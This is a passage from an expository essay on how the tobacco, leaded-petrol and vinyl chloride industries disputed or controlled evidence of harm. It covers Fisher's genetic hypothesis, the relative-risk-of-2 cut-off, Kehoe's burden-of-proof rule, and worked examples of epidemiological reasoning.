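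The committee also had 24 case-control studies of lung cancer, all of which Parascandola and colleagues list as positive. When they recalculated the odds ratios without adjusting for age, the results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, so at least one study looks negative without that adjustment. Their pooled odds ratio was 5.4, about half the cohort figure. One likely reason is that patients in hospital for other diseases include many made ill by smoking, which narrows the difference in smoking between them and the lung cancer patients.

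### A verdict without lung tumours in animals

The committee's ten members came from a list of about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. The Tobacco Institute, among other bodies, could strike any name from the list. In the acknowledgments of the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, the members thanked six cigarette companies and Robert Hockett for their help, which is strong evidence that the industry had been consulted.

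The members judged the evidence by five criteria they had chosen in advance. These included the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, whether smoking came before the disease, and whether the association was specific to lung cancer. Smoking was linked to many diseases, but the ratio for lung cancer was so much higher than the others that the committee considered the specificity criterion met.

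The fifth criterion, coherence, took up the most space. The facts should fit together if smoking was the cause. In five of the cohorts, the death rate rose with the amount smoked. Lung cancer had increased after cigarette smoking did, and more in men, who smoked more. Pathologists had examined the airways of 402 dead men without knowing who had smoked, and found more abnormal cells in those who had smoked more. They took these cells to be forerunners of cancer.

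That last study provided much of the evidence that people had wanted from the failed animal experiments. It showed that ordinary smoking was followed by changes in the human tissue where the cancer starts. Parascandola and colleagues compared six committee verdicts and found that such human tissue evidence was available for all three that named smoking as a cause and for none of the three that declined to.

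The committee applied its criteria loosely in 1964. It named smoking as a cause of cancer of the larynx but discussed timing and specificity only for lung cancer. It did, however, give a reason when it rejected weak human evidence. Two American Tobacco Company studies had found no excess deaths among the company's employees, who smoked heavily. The studies compared employees with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which employees smoked. Those flaws would have been just as serious if the studies had found harm.

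Nor was the committee early. Four groups of British and American experts had already concluded, between 1957 and 1962, that smoking causes lung cancer.

### Rejecting both kinds of evidence

According to a question-and-answer article from 1959, reproduced as *Diagnosis* (2022), Clarence Little, scientific director of the industry's research committee, objected that Hammond and Horn's cohort study had not allowed for sex, personality or previous infections. The objection about sex was a poor one, because the study had followed only men, but personality and infections were at least possible confounders. The article also cites Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation, who said that no statistical study had yet defined the biology of lung cancer.

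Taken together with the objections to painted mice, this makes an argument that nobody in the industry needed to state in full:

1. Experiments on animals are controlled, but animals are not people, so the results do not show that smoking harms people.
2. Studies of smokers concern people, but nobody controlled who smoked, so the results do not show that smoking did the harm.
3. Only evidence that is both controlled and human could show that smoking harms people.
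4. No such evidence exists.
5. So nobody has shown that smoking harms people.

The first two steps contain a good deal of truth, and a sincere person could believe both. The third rules out every verdict in advance, because it requires a trial in which experimenters assign people to smoke for decades. Gori, in *Epidemiologic Evidence in Public and Legal Policy*, comes close to saying this openly. He writes that human trials are "beyond the pale", that only observational surveys remain, and that the causes of diseases such as cancer have therefore proved elusive.

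The third step is also wrong, because the animal and human studies have different weaknesses. Some hidden trait might make people both smoke and get cancer, but it cannot explain the tumours on the mice, since the experimenters decided which mice got the tar. A peculiarity of mouse skin cannot explain why British doctors who smoked died of lung cancer. To dismiss both results, a critic needs two separate explanations to be true.

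Some invented numbers show how much it matters to combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose also that the results of the human studies are ten times as likely if smoking causes lung cancer as if it doesn't, and the mouse results three times as likely. The human evidence alone raises the chance to 53%, and the mouse evidence alone to 25%. Together they raise it to 77%. If the changes in smokers' airways are four times as likely if smoking causes lung cancer, adding them raises the chance to 93%, although none of the three alone would raise it above 53%.

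This multiplication works only when the possible errors are independent. Twenty-four case-control studies that all rely on patients' memories could all be wrong for the same reason, so the cohort studies added more than a twenty-fifth case-control study would have. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* makes the related point that evidence which is very poor on its own can be essential to a strong case.

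Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications about corporate influence on science. One tactic they list is attacking the methods of unwelcome research using criteria that vary with the kind of research. The list can help readers spot a pattern, but it can't show that any particular critic was insincere.

### Fisher's gene

R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, offered the most serious alternative explanation. He proposed that the same genes might make some people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case smoking itself might be harmless. He had some evidence that genes influence smoking, since identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. His explanation was also specific enough for others to examine.

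Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), replied that the excess risk among smokers was too large for an indirect association of this kind. The algebra behind this is short. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A share *p* of smokers carry the gene, and a smaller share *q* of non-smokers. The relative risk for smokers is then

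(1 + *p*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*k* − 1))

The relative risk a gene could produce in smokers can't be larger than the number of times it multiplies a carrier's risk. However dangerous the gene is, the relative risk also can't be larger than the ratio of the gene's frequency in smokers to its frequency in non-smokers. To produce the relative risk of 10.8 in the 1964 report, the gene would have to multiply the risk at least 10.8 times and be at least 10.8 times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. Even if every smoker carried it, no more than about 9% of non-smokers could. Carriers more strongly affected by the gene would also have to smoke more heavily, to account for the higher death rates of heavy smokers.

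No known factor came close to this. Fisher's defenders could fairly answer that nobody in 1959 could look for such a gene, so the calculation shows how extreme the gene would have to be but doesn't rule it out.

The rise in lung cancer was also hard to explain by genes, because a population's genes do not change much in a few decades. Burch (1977), in a letter headed *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that recorded death rates had risen at about the same time in both sexes, although women took up cigarettes some 30 years after men. He had a point, since better diagnosis probably accounted for part of the rise, as Doll and Hill had allowed. But in the figures they cited for England and Wales, the death rate rose nearly tenfold in men between 1901–20 and 1936–39, and less than fourfold in women. Better diagnosis could explain the whole rise only if doctors had improved far more at finding the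 disease in men than in women.

The closest thing to a direct test is to compare pairs of identical twins in which only one smokes. Such a study found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked, but it did not appear until 1996.

Fisher was a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers, and Alberg and colleagues name both him and Berkson among the critics whom the industry funded. That is a good reason to check Fisher's argument carefully, but the size of the risk and the rise in deaths would count equally against his genetic explanation if he had never taken the money.

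### Second-hand smoke and the relative risk of 2

Cornfield's reply depends on a large relative risk, so it is a much weaker defence of research on second-hand smoke. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported more lung cancer among the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers in Japan. Early studies suggested relative risks of up to 2 or 3, but most later estimates were lower. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, judged the published studies consistent with an increase of 20–50%, or a relative risk of 1.2 to 1.5. A large European study that IARC began in 1988 and published in 1998 found increases of 16% for non-smokers married to smokers and 17% for those exposed at work.

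One would expect a small dose to have a small effect. Urine tests in Britain suggested that a smoker's non-smoking spouse absorbed about as much nicotine each day as from smoking a tenth of a cigarette. Extrapolating linearly from the risks of active smokers would then predict about 10% more lung cancer, although Peto and Doll thought such extrapolation dubious. They also pointed out that some supposed non-smokers had really smoked, which would exaggerate the risk, and that almost everyone in the comparison groups had breathed some smoke too, which would hide it.

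The industry used the uncertainty to its advantage. *Relationship of passive smoking to risk of lung cancer* (Lee, Chamberlain and Alderson, 1986), a study with industry funding, found no significant increase in risk and concluded that any effect was small and might not exist. The relative risk was about 1.1, but it was based on 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer, and the margin of error ran from 0.5 to 2.4. *The Times* reported the result under a headline saying there was no significant danger, and within three days the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council had written to every Member of Parliament, enclosing the article. Later that year, *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) noted that Lee's team had found an increase of about 30% when it pooled all the published studies.

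In the 1990s Philip Morris tried to change the rules for using epidemiological evidence. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had drafted a code of "good epidemiology practices", and Philip Morris promoted its own version in Europe. Under this version, according to a panel in Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, policymakers would disregard relative risks below 2 as too weak to justify action. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) describes seminars on the code connected with Philip Morris in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. The European Union had passed no resolution on the code by late 2000.

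British American Tobacco pursued a related plan for formal rules on weighing evidence. In 1995 its managers wrote that such rules would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" based on claims of risk. This is strong evidence of why they wanted the rules, but it doesn't settle whether a cut-off at 2 is a bad idea.

Confounding is one respectable reason to doubt a small relative risk. Suppose a hidden factor doubles the risk of lung cancer, and half of exposed people have it but only a fifth of unexposed people do. That alone produces a relative risk of 1.25, and diet or income could easily differ that much between households. Critics writing for the Cato Institute accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of failing to control adequately for confounding when it classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992. Bero, a critic of the tobacco industry,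 writes that the agency revised its report in response to valid criticisms, though the volume of industry comments probably delayed it.

The second reason comes from the courts, where a person suing for damages usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused their illness. If an exposure does raise the risk, the share of exposed people's cases that it accounts for is (relative risk − 1) / relative risk, which passes one half only when the relative risk passes 2. With no other evidence about the individual, 2 is therefore a natural dividing line. Schachtman Law's *Reanalysis of Epidemiologic Studies* (2012) describes an American appeal court using a small relative risk in this way to reject a claim about the drug Bendectin.

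| Relative risk | If half the exposed have a hidden factor that explains it, the most unexposed people who can have it | Share of exposed people's cases that the exposure accounts for, if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 (smoking and lung cancer, 1964) | 4.6% | 91% |
| 2 (the proposed cut-off) | 25% | 50% |
| 1.25 (typical for second-hand smoke) | 40% | 20% |

Neither reason justifies disregarding every relative risk below 2. A regulator needs to know how many people an exposure harms, but doesn't need to identify them. At a relative risk of 1.25, four in five exposed non-smokers with lung cancer would have got it anyway. The exposure would still have harmed the remaining fifth, though perhaps no patient in either group could win a lawsuit. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the toll at about 3,000 deaths a year among American non-smokers.

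When the relative risk is low, confounding is a reason to look for other supporting evidence, and there was plenty for second-hand smoke. By 1986 IARC had found sufficient evidence that more than 40 chemicals in tobacco smoke cause cancer in animals, and the same smoke at higher doses was already known to cause lung cancer in people. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, a defender of the agency said that it had weighed all the evidence and used the pooled relative risk only to estimate the number of deaths. Under the proposed rule, officials would have had to discard the human studies before considering how well they agreed with the other evidence.

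Researchers could still honestly disagree about the size of the effect. Enstrom (2007), in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, stood by his finding of a weak and inconsistent relationship. Funding also mattered a great deal. Bero describes an analysis of 106 review articles in which the only factor associated with concluding that second-hand smoke was harmless was the authors' affiliation with the tobacco industry, and the quality of the reviews made no detectable difference.

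A cut-off at 2 would also have excluded some of the harm that cigarettes do to smokers themselves. In the 1964 report, the ratio was just under 2 for bladder cancer and 1.7 for coronary heart disease. Heart disease was so common that it accounted for more of the extra deaths among smokers than lung cancer did. For second-hand smoke, Peto and Doll calculated that a relative risk of 1.2 would cause lung cancer in about one in 1,000 exposed non-smokers. They put that risk at more than 100 times the estimated risk from spending 20 years in a building containing asbestos.

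## Leaded petrol and the rule that critics must show actual harm

The makers of leaded petrol said that critics must show an actual hazard, and for about forty years they also paid for nearly all the research that could have shown one. This gave them more control than cigarette companies had, since those companies could dispute the studies of smokers but couldn't stop other people from doing them.

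Leaded petrol contained tetraethyl lead, which prevents knock, the noise an engine makes when petrol burns too abruptly. Researchers at General Motors discovered this effect in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In 1924, General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey began selling it through a joint venture, the Ethyl Corporation.

### A trial under ordinary conditions

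In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general proposed experiments, but the director whose division would have run them objected. In a reply quoted in Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, he said the work might take a year and have little practical use, since "the trial of the material under ordinary conditions" should show whether it endangered people. He suggested relying on industry for data.

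This official had nothing to sell, and he asked for evidence from ordinary human use before there were any animal results to dismiss. Ordinary use is the most realistic test, but it only works if somebody records who was exposed and who fell ill and compares them with people who were not exposed, which nobody had arranged to do.

In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman whether the makers had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, answered that they had given the question serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

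### The Bureau of Mines tests

General Motors and DuPont recognised that people would distrust a private study, so General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and that August the Ethyl Corporation gained the right to approve them as well. In July 1924, months before the Bureau published anything, a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger.

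R. R. Sayers presented the Bureau's work at a federal conference the following year, as recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Over about eight months, the Bureau exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons 188 times to diluted exhaust from an engine running on ordinary leaded petrol. The animals grew as well as unexposed ones and had no symptoms, and the chemists found no stored lead in those they analysed.

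In a second experiment, the petrol contained five times the usual amount of additive. After 206 exposures the animals still seemed healthy, but some animals of each species had stored lead, and those with longer exposure had generally stored more. After six months without cleaning, the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5% lead.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, complained that the Bureau had chosen conditions "fundamentally unsuited to afford information on the real issues". One of his reasons was that the Bureau had diluted the exhaust to avoid killing the animals with carbon monoxide. Sayers estimated that the chamber contained as much lead as exhaust-polluted air with 4 parts of carbon monoxide in 10,000. Henderson had measured only 1 part or slightly more in New York streets, but 10 or 12 in garages, so a garage worker might breathe about three times as much lead as the animals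 had. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that two Harvard professors, David Edsall and Cecil Drinker, were among those who thought the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's authority on industrial lead poisoning, and other critics noted that ventilating the cages had kept dust from building up.

This time, the critics of industry were objecting that a reassuring result was not representative. Henderson's objection was good because he identified the difference, stated which way it would bias the result, and quantified it.

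The Bureau's second experiment partly answered him. Its air held two and a half times as much lead as ordinary leaded petrol could have produced even if all the lead had left the exhaust and stayed airborne. That excess roughly makes up for the fumes being thinner than in a garage. Edsall made a similar comparison at the conference and decided that the two differences from real conditions probably cancelled out. He therefore treated the experiment as the only evidence anyone had of what might happen in garages, and found the amount of lead in the dust alarming. Although he had criticised the Bureau's first report, he didn't reject its later data for being artificial.

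### The deaths at Bayway

Rosner and Markowitz report that between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men in the tetraethyl lead plant at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe neurological symptoms. Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005) gives seven dead and 33 in hospital. Other men had died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released its first findings, and the *New York Times* told readers that the public was in no peril.

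There was now plenty of human evidence, but it came from men who had made or handled the concentrated liquid. Motorists bought it diluted to about 1 part in 1,300, and people in the street would breathe what was left after it burned. The companies were entitled to distinguish between these exposures, and the independent experts who later reported to the Surgeon General did so too. But the question about the public remained unanswered, because nobody had studied people who breathed a little lead every day for years.

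### Kehoe's promise

Ethyl stopped sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington for one day. Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired to investigate the illnesses, said the company's position was that distribution would be "discontinued from that moment" if anyone could show an actual hazard to people handling leaded petrol, to people exposed to its exhaust, or to the public. He said a material so useful for saving fuel should not go "into the discard on the basis of opinions".

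Kehoe did not say what would count as showing a hazard, or who would judge. Nobody could enforce the promise, since Cumming had opened the day by explaining that no federal law gave the Public Health Service authority over such a substance. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, points out that the arrangement suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful. Sales would continue until somebody proved harm, and the public would bear any harm in the meantime.

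Several doctors proposed the opposite burden of proof. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that putting lead in all the country's petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it a year, and said someone must first prove this was not poisonous. M. DeM. Touart, who had treated men with suspected tetraethyl lead poisoning, wanted the petrol withheld until it was conclusively shown to be safe. Taken literally, their rule is as hard to satisfy as any of the tobacco companies' demands, because no study can rule out every small risk.

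Edsall's position was easier to act on. He said doctors had been seeing the effects of lead dust on workers for a century, so the hazard was already established and only its size was unknown. Measuring its size would require careful observation of many people living where leaded petrol was in general use. Kehoe's rule therefore required evidence that could not exist until the public had been exposed. Edsall thought the usual practice in dangerous trades should apply, which was to remove most of a known hazard before approving the conditions.

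Kehoe also argued that day that a result from his own laboratory was unrepresentative. His control animals, which were supposed to be unexposed, had absorbed lead. He explained that the storerooms had run out of space, so cases of returned cans of concentrated fluid had ended up in the room where the animals lived, and that this had no bearing on the dangers of the diluted product. The explanation was plausible, but Henderson thought the accident was a good illustration of what happens when people keep such a material on the premises.

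Kehoe's human controls were more important for what followed. He had examined men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded petrol. The laboratory had finished testing ten of them, along with ten exposed men, and had found lead in the excreta of all the unexposed men, in amounts at least as large as in people who had worked with tetraethyl lead. Kehoe concluded that the lead in the exposed people was unimportant. Aub replied that normal people excreted no lead at all, and Edsall said the result was so odd that there must have been a technical error. Kehoe was probably right about the measurement and the Harvard men wrong, because later researchers also found lead in practically everyone, but he was mistaken to infer from it that the lead in exposed people didn't matter.

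The companies also knew more about what a ban would cost. In April 1925 Midgley declared that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Yet in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol containing 30% alcohol, and had praised the fuel's resistance to knocking. He had a fair argument about price, since he put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, whereas a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of petrol. But the Ford Motor Company told C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce.

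### Seven months and 252 men

The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven independent experts to report by January. The committee studied 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 drove cars that used leaded petrol or worked in garages and filling stations that handled it, and 57 did similar work with unleaded petrol. The other 61 worked in two industrial plants with serious exposure to lead dust. The examiners saw some damage to red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning in muscle strength or gum colour.

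In January 1926 Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that its distribution and use were regulated. They acknowledged that they had studied only a small number of people for a short time, because they had no time to do more. They said that wider use might create very different conditions, and that longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead they had seen caused poisoning in susceptible people or less obvious chronic disease.

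Their caution was justified, because even if none of the 134 exposed men had been poisoned, the true rate of poisoning could have been as high as 2.2%, by the same arithmetic that applies to small groups of mice. A study of working men also could not show anything about children.

The committee had only an estimate of how much lead people in the street were exposed to. Reid Hunt, one of its members, very tentatively put the level at 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air, based on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. By the 1960s, city air held more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, at least fifty times as much, although there was also far more traffic by then.

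The committee urged Congress to fund further investigation under the Surgeon General, but this never happened. Kehoe wrote that the work should go on "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under Public Health Service supervision, because there was no evidence of immediate danger. Sales resumed in June 1926. General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to set up a laboratory at Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed while serving as Ethyl's medical director. He later called the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject".

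Relying on a single source of information is a problem even when the people in charge are honest. If ten independent laboratories each have a 20% chance of detecting a subtle harm in a given decade, the chance that at least one detects it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a single laboratory. Under Kehoe's rule, sales continued as long as research found no harm, and the companies decided how much research took place.

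The early evidence was still in use in 1959. In January of that year, a U.S. Public Health Service committee met to consider raising the maximum amount of tetraethyl lead from three to four cubic centimetres a gallon. To prepare, its members had read the 1925 proceedings and the 1926 report, among other publications.

### Why Kehoe thought the public was safe

Kehoe spent the next four decades developing a theory about lead in the body. It ran roughly as follows.

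1. Lead occurs naturally in soil, water and food, so people have always absorbed some.
2. The body has ways of coping with lead, and excretes about as much as it takes in.
3. Lead does no harm below a threshold, which is about 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood.
4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.
5. So lead from petrol is no hazard to the public.

He had data for most of this. When critics objected that his comparison workers at the Dayton plant had breathed the fumes too, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta. For the second and third steps, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or even years, which gave him more direct human evidence than anything his critics had.

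The second step is weaker than it sounds, though. In the simplest model, the body excretes a fixed fraction *k* of its lead each day, so with a daily intake *I*, the amount in the body settles at *I*/*k*. Someone who takes in a hundred times as much lead also reaches a balance, but with a hundred times as much lead in the body. Balance therefore shows only that the amount has stopped rising, and that amount could still be harmful.

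The threshold in the third step depended on what Kehoe counted as harm, which was lead poisoning that a doctor could recognise in an examination, such as colic or paralysis. An effect that no examination would reveal could not lower the threshold, however common it was. Kehoe told a Senate hearing in 1966 that nobody had found poisoning below 80 micrograms, even in infants and very young children, although Kovarik says Kehoe's research produced a figure of 60 for children.

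### Typical and natural

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, clothing and his own hair kept getting into his samples, so he had to take extreme precautions. He concluded that the contamination was worth studying in its own right.

In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that Americans had at least 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people would have had before industry. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, about one two-thousandth of the level in cities. Patterson argued that the lead concentrations Kehoe had been calling normal were typical but not natural.

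This undermined Kehoe's comparisons as well as his vocabulary. Suppose a natural body burden is 1 unit, the control group has 100 and the exposed group has 120. If harm rises in proportion to lead, comparing the groups shows the effect of the extra 20 units but not of the 99 units above the natural level that both groups share. Kehoe had gone as far as rural Mexico to find people without industrial lead, but according to Needleman and Gee they were contaminated too. Anyone who demands proof of harm in exposed people assumes that there are unexposed people to compare them with, and by the 1960s there may have been none left.

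Patterson had not shown that anyone was ill. His geochemical argument was about quantities of lead, and a hundredfold rise from a tiny amount could still be harmless. He went further than his data when he wrote that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult". But he also argued that harm could be expected below Kehoe's threshold, because classical lead poisoning is probably one end of a continuous range of effects.

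The journal asked Kehoe to review the paper. He recommended publication because he thought its errors were so plain that critics should face and demolish them. This was arrogant, but he supported publishing the paper rather than suppressing it. Others behaved worse. After Patterson refused research support from Ethyl that he regarded as an attempt to buy him, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked for his dismissal. At the 1966 Senate hearing, Kehoe testified that there was better evidence than ever that lead was "not a present hazard".

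### Children's teeth

In 1970 the Surgeon General called for early identification of children with undue exposure to lead, and the federal government put significant money into studying lead's effects for the first time since 1925. Herbert Needleman used some of this money, and published his best-known study in 1979.

Needleman's main innovation was to measure lead in children's milk teeth. Teeth store lead, so they gave a better record of past exposure than the blood samples earlier researchers had relied on. His team collected teeth from about 2,500 primary school children, by Kovarik's account, and compared their lead content with the children's intelligence and behaviour. After adjusting for social class and other confounders, they found that every measure of school performance got worse as lead increased. Needleman and Gee put the average loss at 5 IQ points.

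Industry dismissed a loss of 5 IQ points as small. The loss is hard to notice in any one child, but it is a big change for a population. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and 2.3% above 130. If everybody's score falls by 5 points, 4.8% score below 70 and only 1.0% above 130. No doctor examining these children one at a time would have found the effect, and Kehoe's definition of poisoning would have excluded it.

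Confounding was a reasonable worry, because poor children tend to live with more lead and also do worse at school for other reasons. The best answer is replication in other places, and researchers around the world later found similar results. Critics allied to the lead industry argued that the human studies had not controlled for every possible variable and that the animal studies could not be applied to people. Tobacco companies had used the same two objections.

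They also attacked Needleman personally. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industries accused him of manipulating his data. Advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency eventually dismissed the charge, and the agency endorsed the study. In 1991 he faced a second inquiry, through the National Institutes of Health, at the suggestion of a law firm that represented Ethyl. Kovarik reports that this inquiry vindicated his methods and conclusions. Accusations of misconduct deserve investigation whoever makes them, but neither of these overturned his findings.

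Needleman's study covered lead from all sources, including old paint. To blame petrol, researchers also had to show how much of the lead in people came from it.

### What happened to blood lead when petrol changed

The best evidence came from removing the lead. New American cars began to require unleaded petrol in the mid-1970s, and federal rules reduced the lead in leaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If blood lead is a constant plus a part proportional to the lead in petrol, those figures imply that petrol accounted for about 74% of blood lead in 1976 (37 ÷ 50). That is probably too high, since exposure from other sources, such as paint and the solder in food cans, may have been falling too. But it is far from Midgley's prediction that nobody would be able to detect the lead or its absorption.

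Blood lead in children under six averaged 16.5 micrograms per decilitre when unleaded pumps began to appear. By 1996 the average had fallen 78%, to 3.6. Meanwhile, officials kept lowering the level they considered too high for a child. The table compares these averages with the thresholds. Micrograms per 100 grams and micrograms per decilitre are nearly the same, because 100 grams of blood is slightly less than a decilitre.

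| Blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| 80 | Kehoe's threshold for poisoning |
| 60 | Official US level of concern for children, 1960s |
| 40 | The same, early 1970s |
| 25 | The same, 1985 |
| 16.5 | Average American child under six, mid-1970s |
| 10 | Official level of concern, early 1990s |
| 5 | Level at which researchers later found cognitive impairment |
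| 3.6 | Average American child under six by 1996 |

In the mid-1970s the average child's blood lead level was about a fifth of Kehoe's threshold, which looked like a wide margin of safety. But it was more than three times the level at which researchers later found impairment. Needleman and Gee report that no level of lead now appears to be safe for the developing brain.

### Whether the companies kept the promise

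The manufacturers deserve some credit for stopping sales for about a year in 1925 and 1926, before anyone had shown a hazard to the public. But when the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules in 1973 to reduce the lead in petrol, Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned nobody and that the effects reported at low doses were not adverse. They lost on appeal in 1976. The next year, the agency concluded that lead in air and dust was a significant source of exposure and could damage the brain without causing acute symptoms. Needleman's results followed in 1979. Leaded petrol for road vehicles remained on sale in parts of the United States until a ban took effect on 1 January 1996.

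Kehoe had promised little, because he left the companies to decide when somebody had met his condition. Some of the people involved may never have believed that anyone had. In 1975 J. F. Cole, an advocate of leaded petrol, wrote that ignorance about the effects of lead was "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions". Cole fairly pointed out that nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe. But Kehoe had cited the lack of evidence in 1925 as his reason for letting sales continue while research went on, and Cole was still giving the same reason after fifty years of research.

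Much of the decline in leaded petrol also had a cause unrelated to proof of harm. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so the cars needed unleaded petrol.

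## Chemicals whose animal results came before the human cases: vinyl chloride, formaldehyde and PFAS

The first clear evidence that vinyl chloride and formaldehyde cause cancer came from experiments on rats. Rat experiments also gave early signs of harm from C8, one of the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS. The chemical industry ran or helped to pay for most of these experiments, so companies usually had the results before anyone else. In all three cases, the animal results can be compared with what later studies of people added.

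### Vinyl chloride: from 30,000 parts per million to 250

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. *Vinyl chloride* (Soffritti, Sass and colleagues) reports that the industry's trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, in effect set the American workplace limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) in 1954. In 1959, a consultant to Union Carbide noted that this limit was based on a single guinea pig study from the 1930s. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) quotes a letter from the same year in which a Dow Chemical toxicologist told a counterpart at B.F. Goodrich that 500 ppm would produce "rather appreciable injury" in anyone who breathed it all day. He asked the recipient to keep this in confidence. Dow published its findings of liver damage in rats and rabbits in 1961 and recommended a limit of 50 ppm, but the industry kept to 500.

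Some human evidence followed in 1964, when John Creech, the doctor at Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, found workers whose finger bones were dissolving, a painful condition called acroosteolysis. Goodrich asked Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's physician, to investigate, and he called it an entirely new occupational disease. In 1969 University of Michigan researchers working for the trade association recommended enough ventilation to bring vinyl chloride below 50 ppm. The association's health committee voted seven to three against accepting their report as written. It accepted a version that called the cause unknown and treated 50 ppm only as a sign of adequate ventilation.

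There was some real doubt about the cause. Falk and Steenland (1998), in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride*, find it puzzling that a disease that can appear within a year or two of first exposure went unreported until the 1960s, even though men had been doing the work since the 1940s. The researchers had recommended a lower limit despite that doubt, but the legal limit stayed at 500 ppm until 1974.

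P. L. Viola, the doctor at the Belgian company Solvay's Italian factory, discovered the cancers by accident after the company asked him to study the bone disease in animals. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975) notes that he failed to reproduce the disease and found tumours instead. He had exposed rats to 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for four hours a day, five days a week, for a year, and he reported cancers of the skin and lungs at a congress in Houston in May 1970.

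That dose was 60 times the legal limit, so it was reasonable to question whether the result applied to workers. Viola himself cautioned that it had no implications for human disease. Judge Tom Clark, who later ruled on the industry's challenge to the new limit, thought the companies had apparently relied on that remark when they did nothing (Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*). But some men's exposure came closer to the test dose than the legal limit suggests. Falk and Steenland estimate that workers who climbed into the reactors to scrape them clean were exposed to peaks of several thousand ppm.

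The objection to Viola's dose was reasonable, and Cesare Maltoni of Bologna began testing lower doses in July 1971, with partial funding from four European manufacturers. His project eventually used more than 7,000 rats, mice and hamsters. By late 1972 he had answered the objection by finding liver and kidney cancers in animals breathing 250 ppm, half the legal limit for American workers.

### The confidentiality agreement

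American manufacturers learned of this result only after promising the European companies to keep it secret. At a meeting in Washington on 14 November 1972, the representative of the British company ICI refused to discuss the work until everyone had cleared the note paper from the tables. Two months later the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, formally asked for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride.

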